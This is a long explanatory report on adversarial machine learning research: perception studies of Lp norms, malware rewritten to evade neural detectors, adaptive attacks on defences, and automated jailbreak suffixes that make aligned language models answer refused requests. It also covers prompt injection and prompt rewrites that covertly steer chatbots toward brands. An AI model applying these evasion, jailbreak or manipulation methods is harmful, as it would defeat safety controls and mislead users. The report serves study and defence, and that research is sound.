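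Two images can be a small distance apart and still look different to people. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten 3 and 7 that differ in 63 of their 784 pixels. Under the L0, L1 and L2 distances, an image of a digit can be closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter tested sufficiency with 399 people from Prolific, in a separate study for each of three norms. Different groups chose one of ten labels for what they saw in each of 25 pictures. If the groups disagreed about a picture and its altered version, the two did not look alike. The researchers did not ask people how similar two pictures were, because pictures can be similar in many ways.

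One group saw unaltered pictures, and another saw ordinary adversarial examples, meant to fool only a network. A third saw pictures altered to fool people as well, at about the same distance from the originals. For the L0 norm, a member of the team made these by hand in a photo editor while checking the network's response. The edits changed an average of 4.5 percent of the pixels, or about 35. For the other norms, a program searched for misleading pictures at a fixed distance and used a standard measure of visual similarity to make them look less like the originals. For L2, it started from a picture with a low score on this measure, and for L∞, it lowered the score after each step of the search. The networks were among the hardest to fool at the time.

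| Norm and distance | Pictures | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct when altered to fool the network | Correct when altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the clearest. People misread the edited digits almost every time and were nearly as confident as the people who saw the originals. The two photograph results depend more on the chosen limits, which were generous. An L2 distance of 6 can shift every colour value in the picture by about 0.11 at once, and the team picked it because they found no accepted maximum. An L∞ limit of 0.1 is about 25 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, while many researchers allow only 8. Even the ordinary adversarial examples made people less accurate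 at that limit.

Sharif and colleagues accept that stricter limits might make it impossible to fool people, though those limits might also rule out successful attacks on networks. They do not claim that the adversarial examples in earlier papers were visible. They are concerned that a defender who trains a network to give the original label to every picture within the limit may be teaching it to read an edited digit differently from how people do.

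The obvious substitutes have the same faults. Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure, has a maximum of 1 for identical pictures. The slightly altered picture of a horse scored only 0.36. A photograph of Judi Dench with Daniel Craig's face swapped in scored 0.95, while a noisy copy of the original scored 0.87. The team recommended that researchers also run human studies, whatever measure they use.

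### What a norm makes possible

Researchers who use norms can grant most of this and still defend them. They claim that a model is not robust if a tiny change to each pixel changes its answer, whatever other attacks it resists. Robustness within a small norm limit is then a minimum requirement that anyone can measure and compare. Goodfellow, an early advocate of L∞, makes the modest case that norms are convenient to compute and to study mathematically, and that some preserve a picture's correct label better than others.

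A mathematical limit on the size of the change makes proofs possible. Take the toy score from the start of this report, 0.2 + 0.5a − 0.3b, and suppose an attacker can move each input by at most ε. The attacker lowers the score most by reducing a and raising b by ε each, which reduces the score by 0.5ε + 0.3ε = 0.8ε. If the score is 0.08 above the threshold, no change smaller than 0.1 can push it below. This guarantee covers every altered input within that limit, including ones no attacker has tried. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong of Carnegie Mellon helped extend this kind of guarantee to neural networks by calculating an outer limit on everything the network could output. A similar proof for "all pictures that look the same to a person" would require a formula for that set.

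This reply works if the limit is small enough that the right answer stays the same. It fails for the hand-edited digits, where a model that kept the original label would disagree with nearly every human reader. It also does not show that a guarantee about pixels makes a system secure. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, argue that most defence papers study "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific threat. They give the example of someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate cropping or a crude border, so a defence against invisible changes does not help. Gilmer and colleagues do not object to studying small changes for other reasons, such as understanding how networks work.

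Work on norms has continued. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, an October 2026 paper, studies attacks measured by L1 and cites the 2018 critique.

### The point at which people notice

People may see that a picture has changed long before they mistake a cat for something else, so asking them to name the object is a loose test of whether they notice an attack. Sharif's team acknowledged this and gave airport security officers as an example where a different measure is needed. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured when people first notice a change. Participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and used the arrow keys to strengthen an alteration step by step until they could just see a difference. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks.

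The researchers altered 288 colour values in the cat picture, either at random points or around the eyes. At any given step, both versions had the same number of values changed by the same amount, so they were equally far from the original whatever the value of p. People noticed the change at a median of step 62 for the random points and step 37 for the eyes, so no p-norm matches human vision.

The team then compared measures of the distance between images in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (2020). With each measure, they calculated how far the just-noticeable version of a photograph was from the original for ten kinds of alteration, then divided the largest distance by the smallest. A perfect measure would give a ratio of 1. For the median participant who noticed a change, the ratio was 11 to 18 for L3, about 14 for L∞, 90 to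 143 for L2, and more than 11,000 for SSIM. Even the best ratios were far from 1, though some of the largest were heavily influenced by extreme cases, such as altering a single colour value, which about half the participants never noticed at any strength.

The common L∞ limit of 8 steps out of 255 was too high for one attack and too low for another. People noticed a standard attack on the panda at step 4, so a defender using the limit would be guarding against changes that a person would catch. When the attack altered only a small rectangle in the middle of the cat picture, people did not notice until step 35, although the network already classified the cat as a lynx at step 20. A defender who considered only changes up to 8 would miss that attack.

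Participants in this experiment could flip back to the original photograph whenever they liked. Someone inspecting a picture in practice may have no original to compare it with, and could overlook much larger changes.

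## Tests on malware detectors and on defences

In *Malware Makeover* (2021), Lucas, Sharif and colleagues attacked detectors of malware, which is software written to do harm. The altered programs still had to run, and one wrong byte can crash a program. This is a stricter constraint than for an altered photograph, which only has to look right to whoever sees it. Keane Lucas and Bauer were at Carnegie Mellon. Sharif had moved to Tel Aviv University and the software company VMware, Reiter had moved to Duke University, and the fifth author, Saurabh Shintre, worked for the antivirus company NortonLifeLock.

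Antivirus products use static analysis, which inspects a file before it runs, and dynamic analysis, which watches what the program does as it runs, often in a sealed test environment called a sandbox. The team attacked static detectors, which were neural networks that read the raw bytes of a Windows program and output the probability that it is malicious. To evade a product that also uses dynamic analysis, an attacker must fool the static part, but that may not be enough.

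The threat model resembles the one for the glasses. The attacker has either white-box access or black-box access that returns the probability, and may rewrite the program as long as its inputs, its outputs and the order of its requests to the operating system stay the same. An attacker could also make harmless programs look malicious, so that users tire of false alarms and switch the detector off, but the paper concentrates on hiding malware.

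### Rewriting a program without breaking it

The team trained two published detector designs, AvastNet and MalConv, on programs from VirusTotal, a service that runs each submitted file through dozens of antivirus products. They collected about 278,000 programs, counting a program as malicious if more than 40 products flagged it and as harmless if none did. Leaving out the doubtful cases probably made the task easier than it is in practice. Other researchers had already trained the third detector, Endgame. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 harmless programs, AvastNet caught 95 percent of malware, MalConv 96 percent and Endgame, on a different set of programs, about 92 percent.

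Gradient descent does not carry over directly from images to programs. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but changing a byte from 131 to 132 produces a different instruction. The detectors first convert each byte into a list of eight numbers, for which a gradient can be computed. The numbers that gradient descent produces usually don't match any byte exactly, and substituting the nearest byte may break the program.

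Lucas and colleagues therefore made only changes that keep a program's behaviour the same. They adapted software diversification tools, which other researchers had built for defence. These tools give each copy of a program a slightly different layout, so that an attack written for one copy fails on others. Some swap instructions for equivalents (subtracting −4 does the same as adding 4), and others move pieces of code to another part of the file. An attacker with white-box access uses the detector's gradient to choose which changes to keep, while one with black-box access keeps those that move the detector's score in the attacker's favour.

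The team ran the attack ten times on each of 100 malicious programs that the detectors had caught with high confidence. Swapping instructions alone got at most 52 percent of the programs past a detector in at least one run. Moving code did so for at least 92 percent, even when the files grew by only 1 percent. With both kinds of change and files 5 percent larger, 97 percent of all runs succeeded against MalConv and 95 percent against AvastNet. These rates were still 92 and 90 percent when the team made the detectors strict enough to flag about a third of harmless programs.

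Random rewriting barely worked: the researchers made 200 random variants of each program, and no more than four of the 100 programs escaped any one detector. The attack's success therefore depends on using the detector to choose the changes, not on the changes themselves. The black-box attack took about 30 times as long to run. In at least one of three runs, it got 95 percent of the programs past MalConv, 92 percent past AvastNet and 59 percent past Endgame.

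These figures matter only if the rewritten malware still works, so the team ran three checks. They rewrote ten harmless programs, including a version of Python and a text-search tool, and used them by hand. They rewrote the files of a stress-testing tool, whose own tests still passed. They also ran ten malicious programs in a sandbox before and after rewriting, and each one tried to reach the same Internet addresses, files and system settings both times.

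Only the sandbox check bears directly on malware, and it is small. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about a quarter. The reported comparison also covers what the programs tried to reach, which is a looser test than the threat model's requirement that every request come in the same order. The design of the tools is a better reason to believe that most of the rewritten programs worked, because the tools skip any change they cannot show to be safe.

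### Sixty-eight antivirus products

To find out whether the attack affected commercial products, the team sent rewritten malware to the 68 on VirusTotal. A contract prevented them from using their main collection, so they trained new versions of AvastNet and MalConv on other programs and rewrote 95 malicious files to fool those two and Endgame. They did not build an attack against the commercial products, so any success against them came from transfer of the attacks on these three models.

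| Version of the malware | Median number of products, out of 68, that detected it |
|---|---|
| Original | 55 |
| Compressed with UPX, a common packing tool | 59 |
| Rewritten at random | 42 or 43 (the paper gives both) |
| Rewritten to fool one of the three networks | 33 to 36 |

Packing compresses or encrypts a program's code until the program runs. Malware writers have long used it to avoid static detection, but here it made detection more likely. Random rewriting evaded a dozen products, presumably because they match fixed patterns of bytes. The guided attack accounts for the further drop of six to ten in the number of products that detected the malware.

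Fifteen of the 68 vendors advertised that they use machine learning. A median of 12 of their products had detected the original malware, and a median of seven to nine, about half, detected the rewritten versions. Someone whose computer has only one of these products may therefore be unprotected, though an installed product may notice things when the program runs that a scan on VirusTotal misses. One popular product accepted 85 percent of the files from one version of the attack as harmless. The paper's abstract includes this figure, but it is the worst result among all the products and several versions of the attack, so it doesn't show how a typical product performed.

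### Defending the malware detectors

Earlier attacks on these networks added misleading bytes in parts of the file that never run, such as the end. Lucas and colleagues found that one such attack, by Felix Kreuk and colleagues, worked about as well as theirs. But a simple defence, replacing everything outside the program's instructions with zeros before classification, cut its success rate to below 15 percent in most cases. The attack by Lucas and colleagues changes the instructions, and a version that only moved code still succeeded 92 percent of the time against MalConv.

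William Fleshman and colleagues had proposed another defence, which forbids negative weights in the network's last layer so that an attacker cannot lower the malware score by adding material to a file. This works for a network with one layer, but in a deeper one, an addition to the file can remove a feature in a later layer. Lucas and colleagues found that networks with this defence were as vulnerable to the earlier attacks as networks without it.

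The researchers tried two defences. One rewrites every program into a standard form before classifying it, much as a spelling checker might turn "colour" into "color". This cut the success rate of instruction swapping against Endgame from 62 to 3 percent. It is unreliable against moved code, because an attacker can add conditions whose outcome the defender cannot easily work out, and the standardizing program must then leave the disguise in place.

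The other defence blanks out a random quarter of the instruction bytes before the network sees them. The blanked copy would not run, but the network only has to classify it. For files built to fool a detector without the blanking, the attack's success rate fell from between 83 and 100 percent to between 0 and 20 percent. Accuracy on unaltered files fell slightly. Lucas and colleagues expected that an attacker who prepared for the blanking would get past it without much trouble, and advised vendors to combine these networks with detection methods that do not use machine learning.

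The obvious alternative was adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled attack examples to the training data, as Szegedy and colleagues had tried with photographs. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) evaluated twelve attacks and four defences, and found that adversarial training was the only defence borrowed from image classification that worked well on malware. In 2021 Lucas and colleagues considered it too slow. Each attack took about 5 to 74 minutes on average, depending on the version, and they estimated that a single pass through the training data would take several weeks.

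Two years later, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on weaker versions of the attacks that were quicker to run. This usually made the detectors more robust to the full-strength version of the same attack, and in the best case it cut an attack's success rate from 90 to 5 percent. Adding randomly varied programs to the training data did not help against the strongest attacks, which fits the earlier finding that random rewriting rarely fools a detector. The group's project report, CPS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023), gives the same results.

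The fall from 90 to 5 percent is the most encouraging result for defenders in any of the malware studies, but it is the best of several results, and the detector was trained on the same kind of attack. The team warned in 2021 that an attacker using a new kind of change might still succeed against a detector trained this way. In the 2023 paper, training on some attacks also helped against others, which partly answers that concern.

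Training robust detectors still took a lot of computation. In 2024, Lucas, Lin and colleagues tried to reduce it in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*. They started from Greedy-training, a faster technique that needs no adversarial examples but had produced much weaker detectors. They also looked for quick measurements that predict how robust a detector will be, which let them find the most robust one using roughly 20 to 50 percent of the computation. Raw-byte detectors have other limits besides vulnerability to attacks. Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues (2026) describe them as promising but poor at handling very long files.

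### An attack detector and an attacker who knows about it

The team distrusted the blanking defence's apparently strong results because the test files had been built without taking the defence into account. Two years earlier, in their work on eyeglasses, they had seen a defence fail after similarly strong results.

In their 2019 study of AGNs, the networks that draw the glasses, Sharif and colleagues also trained a network to detect attacks. They used a design by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues that was among the most effective at the time. The detector takes its input from a middle layer of the face recognizer and outputs the probability that a picture is adversarial. The team trained it on 20 photographs each of 170 people plus, for each photograph, an altered copy that evaded recognition. When tested on 20 people it had not seen, it caught every attack and raised no false alarms.

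The detector's results so far were perfect, but it is also a neural network, so an attacker with white-box access can follow its gradient together with the recognizer's. The team added the detector to the generator's objective. Suppose the detector gives a picture a probability of 0.9 of being an attack and 0.1 of being normal, a gap of 0.8. The generator adjusts the glasses to shrink this gap while also pushing the recognizer towards a wrong name. Once the gap drops below zero, the detector passes the picture as normal.

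Dodging then succeeded every time, on edited pictures, against both the ten-person and the 143-person Oxford-based models. Impersonation succeeded every time on the smaller model and 90 percent of the time on the larger, compared with 88 percent without the detector. Adding a perfect detector therefore did not lower the success rate on the larger model. Participants in the 2019 user study did take these glasses for real designs slightly less often than those that fooled only the recognizer. The team did not print these glasses, so the detector might hinder the attack more in front of a camera.

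Researchers call a test like this adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to get past it. Cryptographers have long similarly assumed that the enemy knows how a cipher works, and they keep only the key secret, because a method that relies on a secret design fails once someone discovers it. The detector's perfect score accurately measured how it handled the attackers who matter least, those who didn't know about it.

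Other defences from these years were also broken. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, including Metzen's. Some defenders compressed or otherwise cleaned pictures before classification, hoping to remove the adversarial pattern and leave the attacker no gradient to follow. Attackers replaced the cleaning step with a smooth approximation and followed its gradient, much as the 2016 eyeglass team had done with the step-like tests in the Viola-Jones face detector. The 2015 defence against face reconstruction rounded a model's confidence scores, but its inventors never tested it against an attacker who adapted to the rounding.

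Some defenders reported their own failures. Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen proposed a system called MagNet, which includes a reformer that shifts an altered picture back towards ordinary ones. In *Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples* (2017), they report that when they aimed a strong attack directly at the reformer, every resulting picture fooled it. They argue that this is unavoidable for any imperfect classifier once the attacker has its parameters. They proposed keeping many different versions of the defence so that the attacker does not know which one is in use, much as a cryptographer keeps a key secret.

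### A vote among networks that disagree

*n-ML* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2019) applies n-version programming to image classifiers. In this method, which engineers sometimes use for critical software, several teams write the same program independently and the versions vote, so that one team's mistake does not decide the outcome. The paper came out in the same month as Sharif's dissertation, whose committee included Matt Fredrikson, a co-author of the model inversion papers.

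A plain vote among neural networks helps little, because an altered picture of a cat that makes one network output "dog" often works on the others too. The team therefore trained the networks to be wrong in different ways. Each network learns the correct labels for ordinary pictures, but for adversarial examples it learns wrong labels taken from its own shuffled list of classes. On the altered cat, one network might output "ship", another "frog" and a third "truck".

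The system returns a label only if enough networks agree on it, and otherwise declines to answer. A higher threshold makes attacks harder but turns away more honest users. Suppose five networks each label 95 percent of ordinary pictures correctly and make unrelated mistakes. If at least four must agree, the system gives the correct label for about 98 percent of pictures, but if all five must agree, it does so for only 77 percent. Declining to answer works better against impersonation than against dodging, because a face recognizer that gives no name has still not identified someone trying to avoid recognition, though the refusal could alert a guard.

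The team tested n-ML on handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of German traffic signs. They report that it was roughly as accurate on ordinary pictures as the best single networks, resisted adversarial examples better than the best defences at the time, and in most cases took less computing time per picture than those defences. They tried attackers with black-box access, attackers who knew about the vote but lacked the networks' parameters, and attackers with full access to the defence. For the last group, they adapted the attacks to search for one change that would make enough networks give the same wrong answer.

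That is a better test than the perfect score of the 2019 attack detector. However, n-ML's designers carried out the attacks themselves, and they may have overlooked an approach that a rival would have tried. No outside team seems to have published an attack that breaks n-ML, but few people seem to have used it either, so this is poor evidence that it is secure. There was also little general theory of such defences. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) says the belief that several networks resist attacks better than one rested mostly on experiments, and offers a proof under certain assumptions. Nothing clearly replaced n-ML, but its three designers turned to adversarial training instead of voting in their later work on malware detectors.

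## How far this work shaped later attacks on language models

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that build chatbots on such models also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Researchers call a model with this extra training aligned. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a computer can find strings of text which, when added to a request, make aligned models answer it instead of refusing.

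The paper's methods, references and description of the attacker are better evidence than its author list of what it took from the work of 2015 and 2016. Matt Fredrikson, who had introduced model inversion with colleagues at Wisconsin, was one of its six authors, which suggests that the paper descends from that work. But adversarial examples had become a large field by 2023, with researchers at many universities, and Fredrikson may have worked on two separate problems.

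### Questions from a 2019 lecture

In the 2019 lecture, Bauer introduces questions that security researchers habitually ask. The slides show photographs of a lion, a race car and a traffic light, which a neural network labels correctly, and barely altered copies, which the same network labels as a pelican, a speedboat and jeans. Bauer asks the audience whether this is an attack. To answer, they first need to ask, "What is the attack scenario?" They also need to know whether the scenario limits how the attacker can change the input or what the changed input can look like.

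For face recognition, Bauer says that attackers can make limited changes to physical objects, cannot control the camera's position or the lighting, and must keep the defender from noticing. After each experiment, the slides mark which of these conditions the glasses have met. Bauer concludes that attacks "may not be meaningful until we fix context" and adds that similar principles apply to malware and spam.

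Specifying the context of an attack can also reveal new uses for it. The lecture suggests that people under surveillance could appear to be in many places at once, presumably by having others wear glasses that impersonate them. This would exhaust their pursuers without the glasses having to hide anyone.

Security researchers were asking such questions long before the lecture. In 2006, Newsome, Karp and Song classified attackers by ability in their work on spam filters and worm detectors. A careful description of the attacker in a later paper is therefore not necessarily due to the glasses research.

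### Shared people and shared ideas

Like Fredrikson, Zifan Wang links the older work to the 2023 paper. He is the paper's second author and a Carnegie Mellon alumnus. In 2021, Wang, Fredrikson and Klas Leino, Fredrikson's co-author on *Stolen Memories*, published a method for training classifiers that resist adversarial examples.

*Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the paper, names CyLab as one of the institutions behind it. The announcement connects the work to a 2020 study in which Fredrikson and researchers from CyLab and the university's Software Engineering Institute made image classifiers mislabel pictures by altering them slightly, and it describes the two studies' methods as similar. It mentions neither the glasses nor model inversion.

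According to the announcement, the team first attacked an open chatbot from Meta. Wang then tried the attack on ChatGPT, and to the team's surprise it worked. Fredrikson said they had not set out to attack commercial chatbots. For the 2016 glasses paper, the researchers had planned a separate black-box experiment. By this account, the 2023 team tried black-box attacks only after succeeding against an open model, although their published method is designed to transfer between models.

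Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, later founded Gray Swan, a company that tests and protects AI systems. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a podcast interview from June 2026, they trace the company to more than a decade of research at Carnegie Mellon on weaknesses in deep learning, which goes back to about the time of the glasses. But founders have a commercial reason to stress a long record, and according to the interview, one of their early papers was inspired by Ian Goodfellow, who was not at Carnegie Mellon.

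The 2023 attack also resembles the glasses attack. Both use gradients to search for something universal, either a string that works for many requests or frames that work for many faces, and both teams tested transfer. Zou and colleagues counted a request as a success if any string in a small set worked, much as the glasses team had counted a person as a success if any pair in a set did. By this measure, the strings succeeded on 86.6 percent of 388 requests to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, but on only 2.1 percent of the same requests to Anthropic's Claude 2.

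Yet Zou and colleagues credit these ideas to other people. They cite a 2017 study of images by Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for universal attacks, and Szegedy's team and a 2016 paper by Nicolas Papernot and others for transfer. Sharif's team had also started from Szegedy's method, so the glasses and the strings may resemble each other because both build on the same earlier work.

### Credit to other universities

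The search method builds on work from outside Carnegie Mellon. Zou and colleagues call it "a simple extension of the AutoPrompt method", which researchers at UC Irvine and UC Berkeley published in 2020. AutoPrompt in turn built on HotFlip, a 2017 method from the University of Oregon for fooling text classifiers. Kolter gives the same credit in a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

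Gray Swan's web page about the paper, also called *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describes it as the "first-ever automated jailbreaking method" for large language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its developer's rules. The paper's experiments do not support so strong a claim. When the team replaced their search with AutoPrompt's and kept the rest of their method, it worked just as well on new requests to the open model Vicuna, succeeding 98 percent of the time. The new search did much better only on Meta's Llama 2, where it succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for AutoPrompt's.

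Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, worked at Google DeepMind. Earlier that year they had co-written another paper reporting that automatic searches could not reliably break aligned models, a problem the later paper solved. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini introduces himself as "a computer security person" and presents the history of adversarial machine learning as a cautionary tale. The later paper's security outlook could have come from him as easily as from CyLab.

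Kolter came from machine learning. His earlier research included mathematical guarantees for classifiers, and in the 2023 talk he jokes that he thought he had finally got out of adversarial attacks. The Center for AI Safety supplied computing power, and both Zou and Wang had positions there. Its involvement may help explain why the work targeted language models, since the center works on preventing harm from advanced AI and the security researchers had mostly studied classifiers.

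Fredrikson or Kolter co-wrote three of the paper's 49 references, including a 2016 study of adversarial examples by Fredrikson and Somesh Jha, a co-inventor of model inversion. The paper cites none of the model inversion or glasses papers. The omission of model inversion is easy to explain because it is an attack on privacy. The glasses are closer to the subject, but they fool a face recognizer, and researchers cannot cite everything that shaped their thinking.

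Zou and colleagues warn that a separate detector will not protect a chatbot, because an attacker can target the detector and the model together. Sharif's team, also at Carnegie Mellon, had demonstrated this with its glasses in 2019, but the 2023 paper instead cites Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack on ten detectors. Carlini was a co-author of the 2023 paper.

The university's older research probably contributed most through defences that proved impractical. Zou and colleagues name three leading methods for preventing adversarial examples, including one each from the groups of co-authors Kolter and Fredrikson, and write that almost nobody uses them in practice. The methods need too much computation, make models less accurate on ordinary inputs, and usually work only against a narrowly defined attacker. Zou and colleagues argue that attempts to repair chatbots after training could end the same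 way.

### Three attackers compared

| | Model inversion, 2015 | Printed glasses, 2016 | Attack on aligned models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn a private fact about someone in the training data, or see their face | Avoid recognition, or pass for another person | Get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give |
| Access | Queries to a paid service; in some tests, the model itself | The full model; in one test, queries to a commercial service | The full model for open chatbots; ordinary messages to commercial ones |
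| Limits | Cannot see the training data or break into the server | Can change only their own appearance, not the image file | Can add any text to a request, but cannot change the developer's instructions or the model |
| Who might notice | The service, if it examines its query records | Bystanders and guards | No other person; possibly an automatic filter |
| Who is harmed | People whose records trained the model | The system's operator, and anyone the wearer impersonates | Anyone the attacker goes on to hurt with the answer |

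The most striking change is in the fourth row. The glasses had to be inconspicuous, and much of the work between 2016 and 2019 went into making them so. The strings from 2023 look like fragments of code and stray words. They don't need to look like normal writing, because the attacker is the user and types them into a private conversation.

A further reason, according to Zou and colleagues, is that the threat model for attacking an aligned chatbot is "substantially more clear-cut" than in other attacks, because the chatbot should refuse a harmful request whatever text comes after it. A change to a photograph can be too small to see, but replacing a word is almost always visible. Researchers who attacked text classifiers therefore had to preserve the meaning of the text, for example by using only synonyms, since a classifier that changes its answer when the meaning changes has made no mistake.

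That argument avoids the problem that the hand-edited digits posed for Lp norms, provided every answer to the request counts as a failure. In practice there are still borderline cases, because people disagree about which requests a chatbot should refuse and which answers give real help.

The paper is less clear about harm, the last row of the table. Zou and colleagues wrote that their method added little direct harm at the time because people were already sharing jailbreaks written by hand. Fredrikson told Carnegie Mellon University that making a chatbot produce objectionable text might not be especially harmful, but that the danger would grow as models began to run systems without human supervision.

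In the December 2023 talk, Kolter asks "should we care?" about attacks on language models. He demonstrates the attack by getting ChatGPT to write instructions for starting a car without its key, and admits that this is no great threat when the same information is on the Internet. His main answer is that attacks matter when a model reads text from strangers. For example, an assistant that summarises web pages may follow instructions hidden in a page, which researchers call prompt injection. Kolter compares this to running untrusted code.

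That scenario gives definite answers to Bauer's questions. The attacker is a stranger who controls one web page, the victim is the person using the assistant, and that person might see the planted text. Systems that act on their own appear in the 2023 paper only as a future risk, so its experiments did not cover the scenario that best justifies the research.

### Prompts that favour a brand

*LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at a human-computer interaction conference in 2025, brought together researchers from both of the older lines of work. Its authors include Bauer, Fredrikson and Zifan Wang. Weiran Lin, the first author, had worked on attacks on classifiers with Bauer, Reiter and Sharif. CyLab funded the study, as did the Army Research Office grant that supported the 2023 paper.

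Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker is a company or person that supplies prompts, the requests that people type into a chatbot. Many people find good prompts hard to write, so some chatbots suggest them, some services rewrite them, and some websites offer collections to copy. The attacker wants the chatbot to mention a certain brand, politician or country more often, and can test prompts in advance but cannot alter the model or its developer's instructions. The attack must again be inconspicuous, so neither the prompt nor the answer may make the user suspicious.

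The researchers replaced a few words in ordinary prompts with synonyms. Standard synonym lists were too crude (one offers "raw" for "newest"), so the team wrote its own. A program then estimated which version of a prompt would most favour the target. In one case, changing "the ultimate gas station" to "the premier gas station" raised the share of answers that mentioned Shell from 10.3 to 57.4 percent.

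Altering a prompt rarely had so large an effect. The team tested six open models and made 2,207 altered prompts for each, covering 77 kinds of product and 11 social or political topics. The largest gain was 78.3 percentage points. For targets that appeared in between 0.1% and 50% of answers to the original prompt, the average gain was 0.4 to 2.1 points for brands and 0.3 to 1.7 for social topics, depending on the model. A website that offers a fixed collection of prompts can choose the few that work well, but a service that rewrites whatever its customers type will mostly get the average gain.

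To find out whether people notice, Lin and colleagues asked 845 adults in the United States to imagine shopping with the help of a chatbot. Each person read one suggested prompt, either original or altered, and one answer to it. For each of six products, the researchers had picked a prompt that gained a lot from the change. The table gives the percentage of participants who would choose the target brand and the percentage who listed it among the brands recommended.

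| Product | Would choose it, original prompt | Would choose it, altered prompt | Listed it, original prompt | Listed it, altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 25.0 | 57.1 | 33.8 | 80.0 |
| Internet provider | 23.9 | 39.1 | 46.2 | 78.2 |
| Parcel delivery | 10.6 | 41.4 | 22.7 | 58.6 |
| Games console | 0.0 | 11.2 | 18.3 | 64.8 |
| Investment platform | 14.1 | 40.3 | 38.0 | 58.4 |
| Laptop | 5.3 | 7.1 | 61.3 | 74.3 |

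Averaged over the six products, the share of people who would choose the target brand rose from 13 to 33 percent. This increase was statistically significant for four products, and the increase in people who listed the brand was significant for five. The purchases were imaginary and the prompts were selected for their strength, so the figures describe what a selective attacker might achieve, not the usual effect of rewording a question.

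The evidence that people did not notice the changes is good but incomplete. Participants answered eight questions about each prompt and answer, such as how clear it was and whether anything stood out. In 42 of the 48 comparisons, the researchers could rule out a difference larger than a margin they had set. Two comparisons were inconclusive, and in the other four the groups differed. Three of those four favoured the altered version, but people found the altered prompt about games consoles less clear. In the paper's example of such a prompt, "diverse gaming options" has become "dissimilar gaming options", which few native speakers would write.

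Altered prompts also scored lower for clarity on five of the six products, though most of the differences were small. The researchers strengthened their analysis by adding an equivalence test after they had preregistered the study, because failing to find a difference does not prove that two things are alike.

The design improves on the 2019 study of glasses because participants didn't know an attack was possible and each saw only one version, as a real user would. The study also measured whether the attack changed what people would do.

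Lin and colleagues cite the 2018 paper on Lp norms to support the point that mathematical distance is a poor guide to what people notice. They also cite the 2016 glasses paper as a precedent for the set-up of their user study, although that paper had no user study. References can therefore overstate influence, as here, or understate it, as in the 2023 paper, which does not mention a nearby group at the same university.

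The economic argument in *LLM Whisperer* is weaker than its user study. The team estimates that finding an altered prompt costs at most about 1.2 cents, which three extra mentions of a brand would recover at online advertising prices. But that estimate covers only one query to the model, and the method has to score every candidate prompt. One prompt had 6,144 candidates. At the lowest price the team considers, scoring them all would cost about 37 cents, or roughly 90 extra mentions. A popular prompt could still easily produce that many.

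Bauer has continued to work on this subject. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, a report by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues on a November 2025 seminar in Germany, includes a summary of his talk on the attack and lists him in a working group on how language models manipulate people. The summary gives the maximum gain of 78 percent but not the average.

At the same seminar, Eric Wong, who had worked with Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and was by then at the University of Pennsylvania, spoke about attackers who split a harmful task into parts so that each request looks innocent. This attack also has to go unnoticed, in this case by the company that runs the model. The 2023 paper had treated that company mainly as an obstacle to get around.

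### A call for better threat models

In 2025 a speaker at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning argued that the field had neglected the questions Bauer had asked. The abstract of the talk, *How (not) to hack AI?*, begins by stating that research on the safety, privacy and security of language models "needs better threat models". The speaker accepted that researchers should study the strongest possible attacker, one who uses advanced search methods like those of 2023, but argued that such work had taken up too much of the literature and that few people had checked whether the jailbreaks it finds matter for safety.

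According to the abstract, researchers have mostly ignored attackers who work on a model over several turns of conversation, although such attackers are very common. The abstract also describes the usual measure, the share of attacks that succeed, as unreliable because chatbots have become less inclined to refuse and lecture. A benchmark may therefore record a successful attack when a model gives an answer that its developer now permits.

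The 2023 paper is open to both complaints. Its tests add text to a single request, and it judges success by whether the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. A language model without safety training wrote most of the requests, following examples from the researchers. Zou and colleagues foresaw part of the problem, noting that they might have to adjust the benchmark as developers changed what they prohibit. They also found that people could still improve the attacks. When the automatic strings failed on GPT-3.5, one author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request and then succeeded with nearly all of them.

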